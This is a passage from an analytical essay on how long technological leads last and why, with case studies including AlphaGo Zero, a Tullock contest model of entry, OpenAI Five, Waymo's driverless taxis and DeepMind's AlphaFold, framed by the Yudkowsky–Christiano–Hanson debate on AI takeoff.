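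DeepMind never released its program, so none of these rivals could play against it. They took between three and seven months to produce a program far stronger than any human. Matching AlphaGo Zero exactly may have taken closer to two years, though nobody can date this with confidence. Christiano once estimated from the trend that AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead of the nearest competition, which is much too long as a catch-up time.

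This supports the view that competition had been weak. The old trend reflected what hobbyists and small university groups could do, so it was a poor guide to what Tencent and Facebook could do once they took Go seriously. The same evidence also suggests that Google's special chips, one of the two advantages Yudkowsky had pointed to, could not keep others out for long.

But the rivals had DeepMind's papers. Rebuilding a program from a published description is much easier than inventing it, and knowing that a method works saves a team from many dead ends. The quick catch-up shows that competent teams could copy AlphaGo Zero, but not that they would have produced it by 2018 without DeepMind. Some of the original lead may well have been a capability advantage that DeepMind gave up by publishing.

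### Jumps in other technologies

If weak competition makes large jumps more likely, these jumps should be more common where few people are trying to improve a measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) is the largest collection of relevant cases. It covers 38 technological trends, from the speed of Atlantic crossings to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and counts every result at least ten years ahead of trend as a jump.

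Twenty of the trends had at least one jump. The researchers separated features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, from everything else. They defined a feature as something good to have that is not the main purpose of most of the work. Shipbuilders, for example, mostly want to carry cargo or passengers at a profit, and size is only one way to do that. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7.

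This is the pattern we would expect from Christiano's argument. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is an extreme example. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of trend. It lost money for years and never filled its holds. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years, probably because hardly anyone wanted one.

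The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common they are. The count also depends on the growth curve the researchers assumed. Of the 73 jumps they found in product features, 17 were in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships (eleven in tonnage and six in weight). All 17 disappeared if they instead assumed that ship sizes had been growing along an ever-steepening curve.

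Most importantly, the study did not measure effort. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a measure. A product feature may jump because few people are working on it, but it may also jump for other reasons. For example, a customer can order a bridge twice as long, but not a superconductor that works at twice the temperature.

Nuclear weapons show why total spending is a poor proxy for the number of rivals. The American Manhattan Project cost about 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices and produced a bomb some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. Christiano pointed out that the United States accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions at the time. There was a great deal of money in the field, but hardly any other country could afford such a project during the war. The Soviet Union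 tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, with the help of spies.

### Where one field ends and another begins

One reader of the 2021 debate objected that the argument depends on how broadly people define a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but many had worked on flight, including balloons and airships. Similarly, a small start-up that beats large companies may have been the only firm working on its exact problem. If a small group one day builds a transformative AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano could say that nobody else had been working on that technique. Since a defender could explain any winner this way, the argument makes no predictions.

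Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the example of EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari video games from very little practice and scored nearly three times as well as the previous best program given the same amount. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, might refute Christiano, because EfficientZero improved on a program that DeepMind had put substantial effort into. Christiano replied that DeepMind had not designed its program to learn from so little practice, that a small academic group had held the record, and that scores on this test had been rising quickly anyway. Yudkowsky answered that the work leading to general AI might also turn out to be something few people had pursued since an early prototype.

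Christiano defended his view by defining the field by what people want rather than by the method that wins. He claims that a little-known technology rarely overtakes the best existing one suddenly and by a wide margin at something people care about a great deal. He applies this even to aims as broad as making money. New technologies usually start out worse than the old ones and take years to overtake them. In a large market, investors notice during those years and fund competing projects. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

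Another reader suggested judging start-ups by their average return. If all start-ups, including the failures, earned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5 per cent, large companies would clearly be missing something. If start-ups earned 10 per cent, the famous successes would look more like the lucky winners among ordinary risky investments.

The objection still has some force, because a few inventions matter so much that averaging them with the rest of their field hides their importance. The Manhattan Project, for example, might look like a modest advance in an average over all military technology. But the problem is manageable if people define the task and count the serious teams before they know who won.

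The number of serious rivals in Go depends on whether one wants to explain the score gap or the time others needed to catch up. Few teams were writing Go programs in 2015, and the field was small in both people and money, which helps to explain the score gap. Many more teams were working on neural networks, and some of them could move to Go within months. Catch-up time depends as much on the teams that could switch to a task as on those already working on it.

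### Whether crowds make progress smooth

The same critic also suggested that the causation may run the other way, with the kind of problem in a field determining both how many people work on it and how smoothly it progresses. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many people because ordinary researchers can contribute, while a field that depends on a few large discoveries has room only for the few people who can make them. Adding researchers to a field of rare discoveries would then not make its progress smooth. The number of people working on AI would be evidence of the improvements available today, but much weaker evidence of whether a large discovery lies ahead.

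Someone replied in the same discussion that the size of the discoveries available in a field and the effort put into it can both matter. More effort means more attempts, whose good and bad luck partly averages out. The critic accepted that progress is jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, but doubted that adding people to a field would make its progress smoother.

A small calculation suggests that they are both partly right. Suppose a field depends on a single discovery, and each team independently has a one-in-ten chance of making it this year. If at least one team succeeds, the chance that only one does is 95 per cent with two teams, 80 per cent with five, 59 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with thirty. The discovery improves on the old level by the same amount however many teams compete, but more teams make it less likely that the winner is alone. Reverse causation is therefore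 a serious problem for the view that competition prevents large jumps, and a smaller one for the view that it shortens single-team leads.

Go had already had one such discovery in 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many random continuations. Plaat calls it a paradigm change that greatly strengthened Go programs. As the critic would expect, a small field had produced a large idea. But the idea spread to other teams, and by the time Silver and colleagues ran their tournament, all the strongest rival programs used it.

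The years after 2016 are closer to a test of whether more serious rivals shrink a lead. The game of Go had not changed, but several companies now had a reason to look for discoveries in it. Rivals then took from a few months to about two years to catch up. A better test would be a field where serious rivals arrived but the leader had published nothing, since published work may also help rivals.

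## How the value of winning decides who enters and who follows

If a shortage of serious rivals explains many long leads, the shortage itself needs explaining. Economists usually start with what a winner can expect to gain and what it costs to take part. The gain matters at two separate moments, because entering a race nobody has won is a different bet from copying the winner.

### A model of entry

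The standard model is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives a form in which several teams compete for one prize and choose their effort at the same time. Each team's chance of winning is its share of the total output. In the simplest version, output equals spending, so a team that accounts for a quarter of the total spending has a one-in-four chance of winning.

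Suppose the prize is worth V, one team spends x, and the others spend Y between them. Then

expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

Each extra dollar raises the team's chance of winning by a little less than the one before. The team should stop where one more dollar adds exactly a dollar of expected prize, which happens when V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1. If all n teams are equally good, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x, and the solution is

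spending per team = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

Each team has a 1 in n chance of winning, so its expected prize is V ÷ n. Its expected profit after spending is V ÷ n². *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for contestants who value the prize differently, which reduces to this one when their values are equal.

Now suppose each team must first pay an entry cost F, for example to hire researchers and buy computers before any useful work begins. Teams will keep joining as long as V ÷ n² is at least F, so the number that enter is about the square root of V ÷ F. With an entry cost of $20 million, the model gives these results:

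| | Prize of $80 million | Prize of $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that enter | 2 | 20 |
| Spending per team after the entry cost | $20 million | $380 million |
| Total cost to all teams | $80 million | $8 billion |

A prize a hundred times as large draws only ten times as many teams. Each team spends more to compete, which uses up most of the extra money, and together the teams spend as much as the prize is worth. A prize of $60 million draws only one team, because two would expect just $15 million each, less than the cost of entering. The entry cost matters as much as the prize. The model would again give two teams for the $8 billion prize if entering cost $2 billion, as it might for general-purpose AI.

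The model assumes that luck plays a large part and that the teams know the size of the prize, can raise the money, care only about their average profit and are certain that somebody will succeed. The general form has a parameter, set to 1 in the simple version, for how strongly output responds to effort. If it is 1.5, two equal teams spend more and expect to keep only V ÷ 8 each instead of V ÷ 4. The prize then has to be twice as large to bring in the second team.

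The most important assumption here is that the teams are equally good. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), contestants may have different costs, and those with high costs stay out. If two leading labs can each make a certain amount of progress for a dollar, a third that needs more than two dollars for the same progress should not compete, even if entry is free. With only two teams, a rival whose costs are double the leader's wins one time in three and expects a profit of V ÷ 9. If entry costs $20 million, this rival needs a prize of $180 million to enter, compared with $80 million for an equal rival. A capability advantage can therefore keep rivals out, and an outsider who only counted the teams would attribute the lead to weak competition.

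### Copying the winner

The Tullock contest ends when one team wins the whole prize, so the losers have no reason to continue. Even if twenty teams compete for $8 billion, the winner may remain alone forever. If the other nineteen did continue, each succeeding at the rate of 0.25 a year used earlier, the first of them would catch up in about two and a half months on average.

A team deciding whether to follow has to compare the value of a second success with the cost of copying the first. Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, as it was in Go. But in a prestige field, a second success may be worth too little to justify even cheap copying, so a lead can last because nobody contests it. In an ordinary market, the second-best product still earns revenue, as the second-largest taxi company in a city does, so followers should keep entering until no profit is left.

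Followers also limit what the leader can earn. In a discussion of AlphaGo on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader imagined that the program designed excellent houses instead of playing Go. The reader argued that customers would pay no more for it than the cost of building a similar program, which would be low because Google had put so few resources into the original. If firms expect easy copying to reduce the winner's earnings, fewer of them will enter.

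Firms also don't always enter when a result would be useful to them. Drug companies, for instance, had an obvious use for accurate protein structures but largely left the prediction contest to others.

### Two video games that nobody went back to

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. That figure slightly overstates its success, because it counts as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The program played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 characters and without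 a few of the more complicated items.

The training run ended on 22 April 2019, and OpenAI moved on to other work. No well-funded team seems to have tried to match the result since, so the catch-up time is already more than seven and a half years. Judged only by catch-up time, this lead is far more impressive than the one in Go.

It is poor evidence of a capability advantage, though. OpenAI used a published training method and ran it at a very large scale. When Berner and colleagues trained a second program from scratch with the final design, they needed about a fifth of the computing, and the new program beat the old one in 98 per cent of games. Cost can't have kept everyone away for long either. The original run used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). A year later, OpenAI used about 3,640 to train GPT-3, and many companies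 have since paid for far larger runs.

A second champion Dota program would have brought its makers very little. The main tournament of 2019 had a prize fund of more than $35 million, but that money was for human players. Valve, the game's publisher, also keeps changing the rules, and OpenAI had to move its program to a new version eight days before the match with OG. A follower today would be learning a different game and could not play OpenAI Five on equal terms. Besides fame, OpenAI gained a training system that it also used for its work on robot hands, but another company could build such a system without working on Dota.

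Tencent trained a program to play Honor of Kings, a game it owns that is very similar to Dota 2, and tested the program against professionals in 2019. The company had the money, people and computers to attempt Dota 2, but it had a business reason to choose its own game.

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and can see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten of eleven games against two professionals, in matches DeepMind revealed in January 2019. By October, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server with each of the game's three races. DeepMind then stopped competing against people, but later used recorded matches to study how programs learn from past data.

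AlphaStar attracted followers. A program from Inspir.ai, a Chinese start-up, beat two professionals at a live event in June 2020, and later that year researchers at Tencent described a program that played one of the three races at a high level. Both groups used much less computing power than DeepMind. Neither seems to have matched AlphaStar's ranking with all three races against opponents who did not know they were playing a machine. A few exhibition wins are weaker evidence than a ranking, because people who play a program many times learn its weaknesses.

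These leads fit the idea that followers need a reward. They can't prove it, since nobody knows how a determined rival would have done.

### Why volunteers caught up in chess

Chess looks like another field where companies had little to gain from building a rival program. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to several games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. DeepMind did not release it.

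Volunteers built a rival to AlphaZero anyway. Early in 2018 Gary Linscott, who had worked on Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero, using code from a similar volunteer project for Go. Supporters ran training games on their home graphics cards and sent in the results. In May 2019 Leela beat a newer and stronger Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had beaten, by 53.5 points to 46.5, in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading tournament for chess programs. Leela never played AlphaZero, so nobody can say exactly how long it took to catch up, but about a year and a half is a reasonable estimate. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of their own and retook the lead.

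The volunteers had no commercial reward, but they had other reasons to follow. Chess players use these programs to analyse their games, and programmers had been entering them in tournaments for decades. The work of copying was also unusually easy to divide among volunteers, because thousands of home computers can play chess against themselves separately and late results do little harm. OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned from batches of about two million frames every two seconds. The machines that played its training games sent back data about once a minute, and Berner and colleagues found that the program learned better with less delay. Volunteers with home internet connections would have struggled to supply that much data that quickly.

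Whether a lead will last depends on more than whether there is money in second place. Hobbyists will follow without a financial reward if they care about the result and have the resources to do the work. Dota 2 had millions of enthusiasts, but they had no practical way to pool their computers, and the game's rules would have changed before they finished the work.

### Waymo's long lead in a valuable market

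Driverless taxis are the opposite case, a market widely expected to be enormous. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and later turned the project into a separate company, Waymo. By 2019 more than sixty companies held permits to test such cars in California, including subsidiaries or partners of General Motors, Ford, Uber and Amazon. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat.

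Six years later, Waymo is still well ahead in the United States. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares the companies' published mileage. Outside the country, Waymo's largest competitor by distance driven may be Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. *百度Q3财报* (Yang Liang, 2026), a report on Baidu's results, says Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter.

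| Operator | Period in 2026 | Miles per week | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | April to June, average | 3.90 million | Driving with no staff aboard |
| Apollo Go | July to September, average | About 1.6 million | "Autonomous" driving, possibly with staff aboard on some trips |
| Tesla | Best week, in October | 0.56 million | Driving with no safety monitor aboard |

Waymo's fleet drives about seven times as far each week as Tesla's and well over twice as far as Apollo Go's. It has about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and serves 15 American cities.

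Miles driven are an imperfect measure of how well a company's cars drive or how many people they carry. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard in the third quarter. The distance rose by 18 per cent from the previous quarter, while rides fell by 3 per cent. Even so, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the company gave 10,000 a week across all its cities in May 2023.

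The lead is also smaller in some places than in others. In Austin, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in the week ending 18 October, more than Waymo's spring average of 406,000. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). However, a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet.

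How long rivals took to catch up with Waymo depends on what they had to match. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, twenty months after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Tesla's record of driving without a safety monitor starts in January 2026, more than five years after the Phoenix opening. Measured by distance, Tesla's best week this autumn roughly matched what Waymo was driving in the middle of 2024, which put Tesla a little over two years behind. Nationally, no rival has yet matched what Waymo does now.

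#### Rivals that left

Cruise's success did not last. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Uber had already handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, and Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

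The contest model offers a rough explanation. The valuation reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) can stand in for the prize. If entry costs $10 billion, the prize is 12.6 times the cost of entry. The square root of 12.6 is about 3.5, so the model gives three teams. This estimate is loose, because the valuation already includes Waymo's lead, and the $10 billion is based on General Motors' spending, which covers much more than getting started. But it shows how a very valuable market can support only a handful of serious rivals. Dozens of companies entered because they thought the problem would be much cheaper to solve, and most left when they learned otherwise.

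Those who stayed needed owners willing to lose money for a long time. Waymo belongs to a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that also contains several smaller businesses. Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo has also raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). It plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Amazon can afford similar losses, and its subsidiary Zoox now runs a service in Las Vegas.

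#### Safety and permission

In many places, a driverless taxi company needs permission to operate, and its safety record helps it get and keep that permission. Waymo estimates that it had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over about 271 million miles than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies roughly three where human drivers would have had 58.

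The company calculated these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a safety advantage. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record may not hold elsewhere.

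A rival cannot copy a safety record, but it may not need one as long as Waymo's. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have one serious-injury crash about every 4.7 million miles. If a company's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 14 million miles without such a crash. At the pace of its best week, Tesla would cover that distance in about six months. If its cars had one or two serious crashes, it would need considerably more miles to show that they were safer than human drivers. The need for a safety record therefore helps explain why small companies fell behind, but it should not hold back a large, careful competitor for many years.

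Rules vary by state, which affects where rivals can catch up. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions. In August 2026, California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, including San Diego and Sacramento, though the company plans to expand gradually.

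US policy has kept out what might have been Waymo's strongest competition. In January 2025 the government issued a rule against Chinese automated-driving software in new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Baidu has expanded its Apollo Go service elsewhere. By the end of October 2026 Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles), not far short of Waymo's total in June. Yang reports that it is active in 30 cities, has doubled its fleet in Dubai and is testing in London. Waymo's lead looks much more ordinary worldwide than it does within the United States.

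#### How much of the lead was capability

The driverless taxi market is close to the earlier thought experiment, in which several rich firms join a contest determined to win. Waymo kept some of its lead against that competition, so some of it must come from better engineering or from the ability to keep paying for it. But Waymo also started several years before most of the others, and a serious accident removed Cruise, its closest American rival. If Cruise's car had stopped in time, people might now describe driverless taxis as a two-company race, so it is hard to tell how much each of these factors contributed to Waymo's lead.

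Tesla's recent growth suggests that Waymo's advantage is shrinking. Kothari reports that Tesla announced its ten-millionth autonomous mile in December 2026, about a year and a half after its first taxi rides, while Waymo needed ten years to reach the same distance. The comparison is tilted in Tesla's favor, because Tesla may have counted miles with a supervisor aboard, and it started with chips and methods that did not exist when Waymo began in 2009. Still, one would expect a follower to grow this way in a market where second place is profitable.

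### Why valuable leads are harder to copy

DeepMind lost almost nothing by publishing how AlphaGo Zero worked. It had no Go business to protect, and the paper brought it fame. A company with a valuable product has more to lose. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that a former engineer had taken about 14,000 confidential files before starting a company that Uber bought. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. Waymo publishes a good deal about its safety, which helps it win over regulators and passengers, but competitors can learn little from this about how to build the system.

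Another reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that an advance may be harder to replicate when its inventors are more secretive. In the earlier example, a single rival with access to the leader's paper took a year on average to catch up. If four rivals each had to work out the method for themselves, at a rate of 0.25 per year, the first to succeed would also take a year on average. So even if a more valuable market attracts three more rivals, they may not catch up any sooner if the money also persuades the leader to stop publishing.

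## What a real capability advantage consists of, and the case of protein structure prediction

Secrecy protects a lead only if the leader has something that rivals can't easily get elsewhere. This may be computing power, a new method, good engineering, unpublished know-how or an unusually able team. Rivals can acquire some of these much faster than others, so how long they take to catch up is a clue to what produced the lead.

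| Part of the advantage | How a rival can get it | Likely delay | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Buy or rent it | Weeks or months, given enough money | The lead shrinks when the leader has to use the rivals' budget |
| New method | Read the paper, or work it out from hints | Months after publication | Rivals' scores jump when they adopt it |
| Engineering | Hire engineers, or use released code | Months to two years | Rivals who know the method still do worse until they have the code |
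| Unpublished know-how | Hire people who have it, or rediscover it | Hard to predict | Rivals stay behind until it leaks, then catch up quickly |
| Concentrated staff | Build a similar team | Years | The same team takes the lead again after rivals have copied its earlier work |

The delays are rough guesses. Engineering here means getting a large system to work reliably and fast, and know-how means the lessons from failed experiments that rarely appear in papers. Concentrated staff means enough of the right people working full time on one problem.

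These parts also help produce one another. A team with more computing power can test more ideas, so it is more likely to find a new method first. Outsiders see the method but tend to overlook the hundreds of experiments behind it.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky stressed how simple AlphaGo Zero was. The earlier AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it started by studying human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned without human games or hand-designed Go features.

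As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson believed that accumulated knowledge and specialised components matter more than a system's basic design. On that view, a laboratory entering a new field would need components from many other companies, which would also sell to its rivals, so it could not get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed hardly any such components, so Yudkowsky looked to Google's own chips and DeepMind's "silo of expertise" for what held rivals back.

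Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Programs sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can by hand, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But most useful software combines many tools, and the main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. He expected the same of any system broad enough to do most of the work in an economy, so he saw one more simple tool as weak evidence that one team could outperform the rest of the world. He accepted that if a few simple tools were enough, the team that found the last one might gain an enormous advantage. He doubted that a few would be enough, but thought neither view was easy to disprove.

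Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether broad ability needs many parts. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. General-purpose models provide some support for his view of how AI works, since models with one fairly simple network design now write software, translate and prove theorems.

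The simplicity of AlphaGo Zero's method is only weak evidence about which team will hold an advantage, because a simple method is also easy to copy. Rivals needed two years at most to rebuild AlphaGo Zero from DeepMind's paper. If the program had needed hundreds of specialised components, it would have been harder for DeepMind to build, but also harder for others to copy. The expertise Yudkowsky pointed to was probably real in October 2017, but it did not stop others from catching up for long once DeepMind had described its method.

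### One algorithm in several games

AlphaZero, the program that beat Stockfish at chess, used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each. It also beat the shogi program Elmo, winning 90 games out of 100 and losing eight. Leading in three games might seem much harder to attribute to a lucky choice of field than leading in one. If a lab had an even chance of leading in each game, and the results were independent, it would lead in all three only one time in eight.

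The results were not independent, though. In all three games, two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a computer can play as many practice games as needed. An algorithm that suits one will probably suit the others. DeepMind made one choice, to work on games of this type, so the three leads count as little more than one piece of evidence against selection.

DeepMind can't have owed its lead to a peculiarity of Go or to a staff of Go experts, because the method also worked in chess and shogi. Chess had also been less neglected than Go, and its best programs were the result of decades of careful work. But nobody had put comparable resources into learning chess from scratch, and once volunteers knew that it worked, they caught up in about a year and a half. DeepMind's advantage in chess seems to have been mostly the method, together with the computing power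 to try it first.

A better test would be a lead in a field where DeepMind's games algorithm was no use. Protein structure prediction can't be learned through self-play, so DeepMind had to work with a limited set of measured structures and design new networks for them. The games algorithm could not explain a lead there.

### The contest and its score

The large lead in protein structure prediction is the hardest one to explain by weak competition. Scientists had worked on the problem for half a century, and drug companies had an obvious interest in a solution.

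The CASP contest is blind. Experimenters who have just worked out a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence before publishing the structure. Entrants usually have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. The hardest targets resemble no known structure, so entrants cannot adapt an old one.

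The main accuracy score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the definition:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within one ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 40 per cent of the atoms are within one ångström, 65 within two, 85 within four and 98 within eight, the score is 72. AlQuraishi's rule of thumb in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* is that a random guess scores about 20, a roughly correct overall shape about 50 and an accurate one about 70. A score above 90 means the small details are right as well.

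### A modest lead in 2018 and a huge one in 2020

At the 2018 protein structure prediction contest, CASP13, DeepMind faced nearly a hundred other entries, and its lead was smaller than the headlines suggested. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written just after the contest, AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold had made about 1.8 times the progress expected between one contest and the next. Contests are two years apart, so AlphaFold was about 1.6 years ahead of trend (1.8 × 2 − 2). He cautioned against relying too heavily on the trend, because it rested on only the few most recent contests. The advance between the 2014 and 2016 contests had been about as large in absolute terms, but academics made it, and hardly anyone outside the field heard about it.

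DeepMind's advantage was also confined to the harder targets. The entrants had to predict 112 domains, which are sections of a protein that fold more or less on their own. The average accuracy score across all of them was 71.7 for Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, 71.0 for a group called MULTICOM and 70.5 for DeepMind's AlphaFold. DeepMind came first by a clear margin in the category for new shapes, so it must have been behind Zhang's group on average on the remaining targets.

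AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020. It competed against 145 other entries and had a median score of 92.4, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, while the next-best predictions scored below 60. On some targets, AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 and the runner-up did no better than a random guess. It had this lead even though other groups had improved a great deal in the previous two years.

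The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group behind them had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Cheating became hard to believe when experimenters used the predictions to solve structures that nobody knew. Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years on a membrane protein and solved its structure within hours of receiving AlphaFold 2's prediction.

### Ten researchers against hundreds

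AlQuraishi counted about ten people on DeepMind's 2018 team, which competed against dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers. By 2020 the team had grown, and 18 people shared first authorship of its contest abstract, but it was still far smaller than the rest of the field combined.

DeepMind, however, had far more computing power. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the 2020 contest, reports that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own chips, roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics chips. The Baker and Zhang groups said they had used about four graphics chips for a couple of weeks. The student estimates that DeepMind had around 100 times as much computing power, though the ratio based on chip counts alone is about 25 to 50. Even at those lower ratios, an experiment that took the Baker group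 a month would have taken DeepMind between 14 and 29 hours.

That speed affects which ideas a team finds. DeepMind originally assembled its predictions from fragments of known proteins, as many other teams did. Halfway through the 2018 contest, it discovered that a much simpler procedure worked just as well. The first AlphaFold predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids should be, turned these predictions into a smooth function, and adjusted the whole chain step by step to minimise it. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind would probably not have found this if it had been unable to try so many alternatives. He guessed that about half of the 2018 improvement came from such ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the network. If so, he added, academic groups should be able to improve substantially soon.

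Computing power was a barrier for universities, but not for the largest drug companies. The Oxford student estimated that repeating the final training run on rented machines would cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that DeepMind's total computing bill was probably several million dollars. The largest drug companies spend more than that on research every day.

### AlQuraishi's diagnosis

AlQuraishi, one of the academics whom DeepMind beat at protein structure prediction, blamed both universities and drug companies for the loss. He wrote that the problem, unlike Go, had direct applications and that more than a handful of researchers had worked on it.

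AlQuraishi complained that the hundreds of researchers at universities did not work as one large team. Groups guarded their ideas until the contest results came out, so the field shared what it had learned only once every two years. Jinbo Xu's group could predict distances between amino acids but used a simple method to fold the chain, while Zhang's group had an excellent folding method but gave it cruder information. AlQuraishi thought the two together could perhaps have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Universities also employed hardly any professional software engineers, whose work was probably responsible for much of AlphaFold's success.

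After the 2020 contest he gave more of the credit to people and organisation. He thought a different team, even at DeepMind, would probably have had a different result. DeepMind's team consisted of experienced professionals who could stay on one problem for years. In a university, students and junior researchers leave every few years and each needs a personal achievement to get the next job, so sharing the credit for one result among eighteen people would be a poor career move for most of them.

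He was harsher about the drug companies. They employed hundreds of thousands of people between them, yet had let an outsider with almost no experience in molecular science win at a problem that mattered far more to them than to Google's parent company. He asked readers to imagine a drug company suddenly beating every technology company at image recognition.

### The case for the defence

Academics can fairly claim some of the credit for AlphaFold. The Oxford student pointed out that publicly funded laboratories had measured most of the structures DeepMind trained its system on and written much of the software it used. Taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on this work than DeepMind had on AlphaFold. *3 = 1 + 2*, a review from within the field, traces the first AlphaFold's general approach back nearly ten years. But this earlier work can't explain DeepMind's lead, because every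 other entrant had access to the same data, tools and papers.

The drug companies' best defence is that predicting protein structures was less valuable to them than it looked. AlQuraishi himself wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a new drug comes later, in testing. Chemists also need to know a protein's shape with a drug attached, often to within less than an ångström, and AlphaFold 2 did not offer that. AlQuraishi had wanted the companies to work on the problem mainly because a strong research programme would attract talented people.

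A company could also benefit from waiting. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, and businesses could soon use the system for free. A drug company that had spent millions on a rival would have gained little from it. This is the same second-place problem as in Go, although protein structure prediction has far more practical value.

### Whether this was weak competition

The academic groups wanted to solve the problem and had considerable talent, but they lacked computing power and engineers. Drug companies could have paid for both but did not try. So although the 2018 contest had more than ninety entrants, DeepMind possibly had no serious rival.

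Weak competition seems to explain most of the 2018 result. The lead was small, and two academic groups already had most of the necessary ideas between them. A single well-run team with a few million dollars might well have matched the result.

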